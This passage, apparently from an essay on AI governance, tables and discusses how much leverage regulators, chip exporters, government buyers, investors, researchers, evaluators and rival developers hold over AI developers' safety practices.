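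The dismissals also show a limit to changing a developer from inside. Researchers can persuade managers only if they are willing to listen, and unwilling managers can remove researchers one at a time. Staff have much more power when they act together, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when employees prepared to follow Altman to Microsoft.

### Which choosers have leverage

| Chooser | Does the developer need what it offers? | Can the developer replace it? | Leverage over safety |
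|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator of a large market | Yes | Hardly | Strong if it is willing to restrict a model |
| Chip exporter | Yes | Partly | Strong, but Washington has used it to slow developers, not to improve their safety |
| Government buyer | Less as the developer grows richer | Usually | Weak alone, stronger if many buyers set the same terms |
| Investor | Yes, until it has the money | Usually | Weak after the sale, and weak in votes where insiders keep control |
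| Individual customer | Only in large numbers | Yes | Mostly apparent |
| Researcher | Yes, if the skill is scarce | One person, usually | Weak alone, strong in a large group |
| Outside evaluator | When its credibility matters | Often, with a friendlier evaluator | Mostly borrowed from regulators, buyers and the press |
| Rival developer | Yes, if the developer wants to slow down safely | No | Potentially strong, but only if each can check the other |

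It is easy to overestimate how much leverage government buyers have. A developer with plenty of other customers could refuse even the Pentagon, which has one of the largest budgets in the world. Buyers would have more influence over a smaller developer, or one trying to win its first government work. Several governments could also gain influence by together refusing to buy from any developer that wouldn't accept the same tests.

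Investors are powerful only for a short time. A fund that wanted Anthropic to write a right to shut down into its governance had its best chance before November's share offering, while the company was still raising money.

Rivals may have the most underused leverage, because a developer that would slow down if others did needs their restraint and can't get it from anyone else. But if xAI or a Chinese developer doesn't want to slow down, it doesn't need that restraint, so offering mutual restraint gives careful companies leverage mainly over one another. To influence the rest, they need a government that can restrict access to chips or markets and is willing to restore it when a developer meets its terms.
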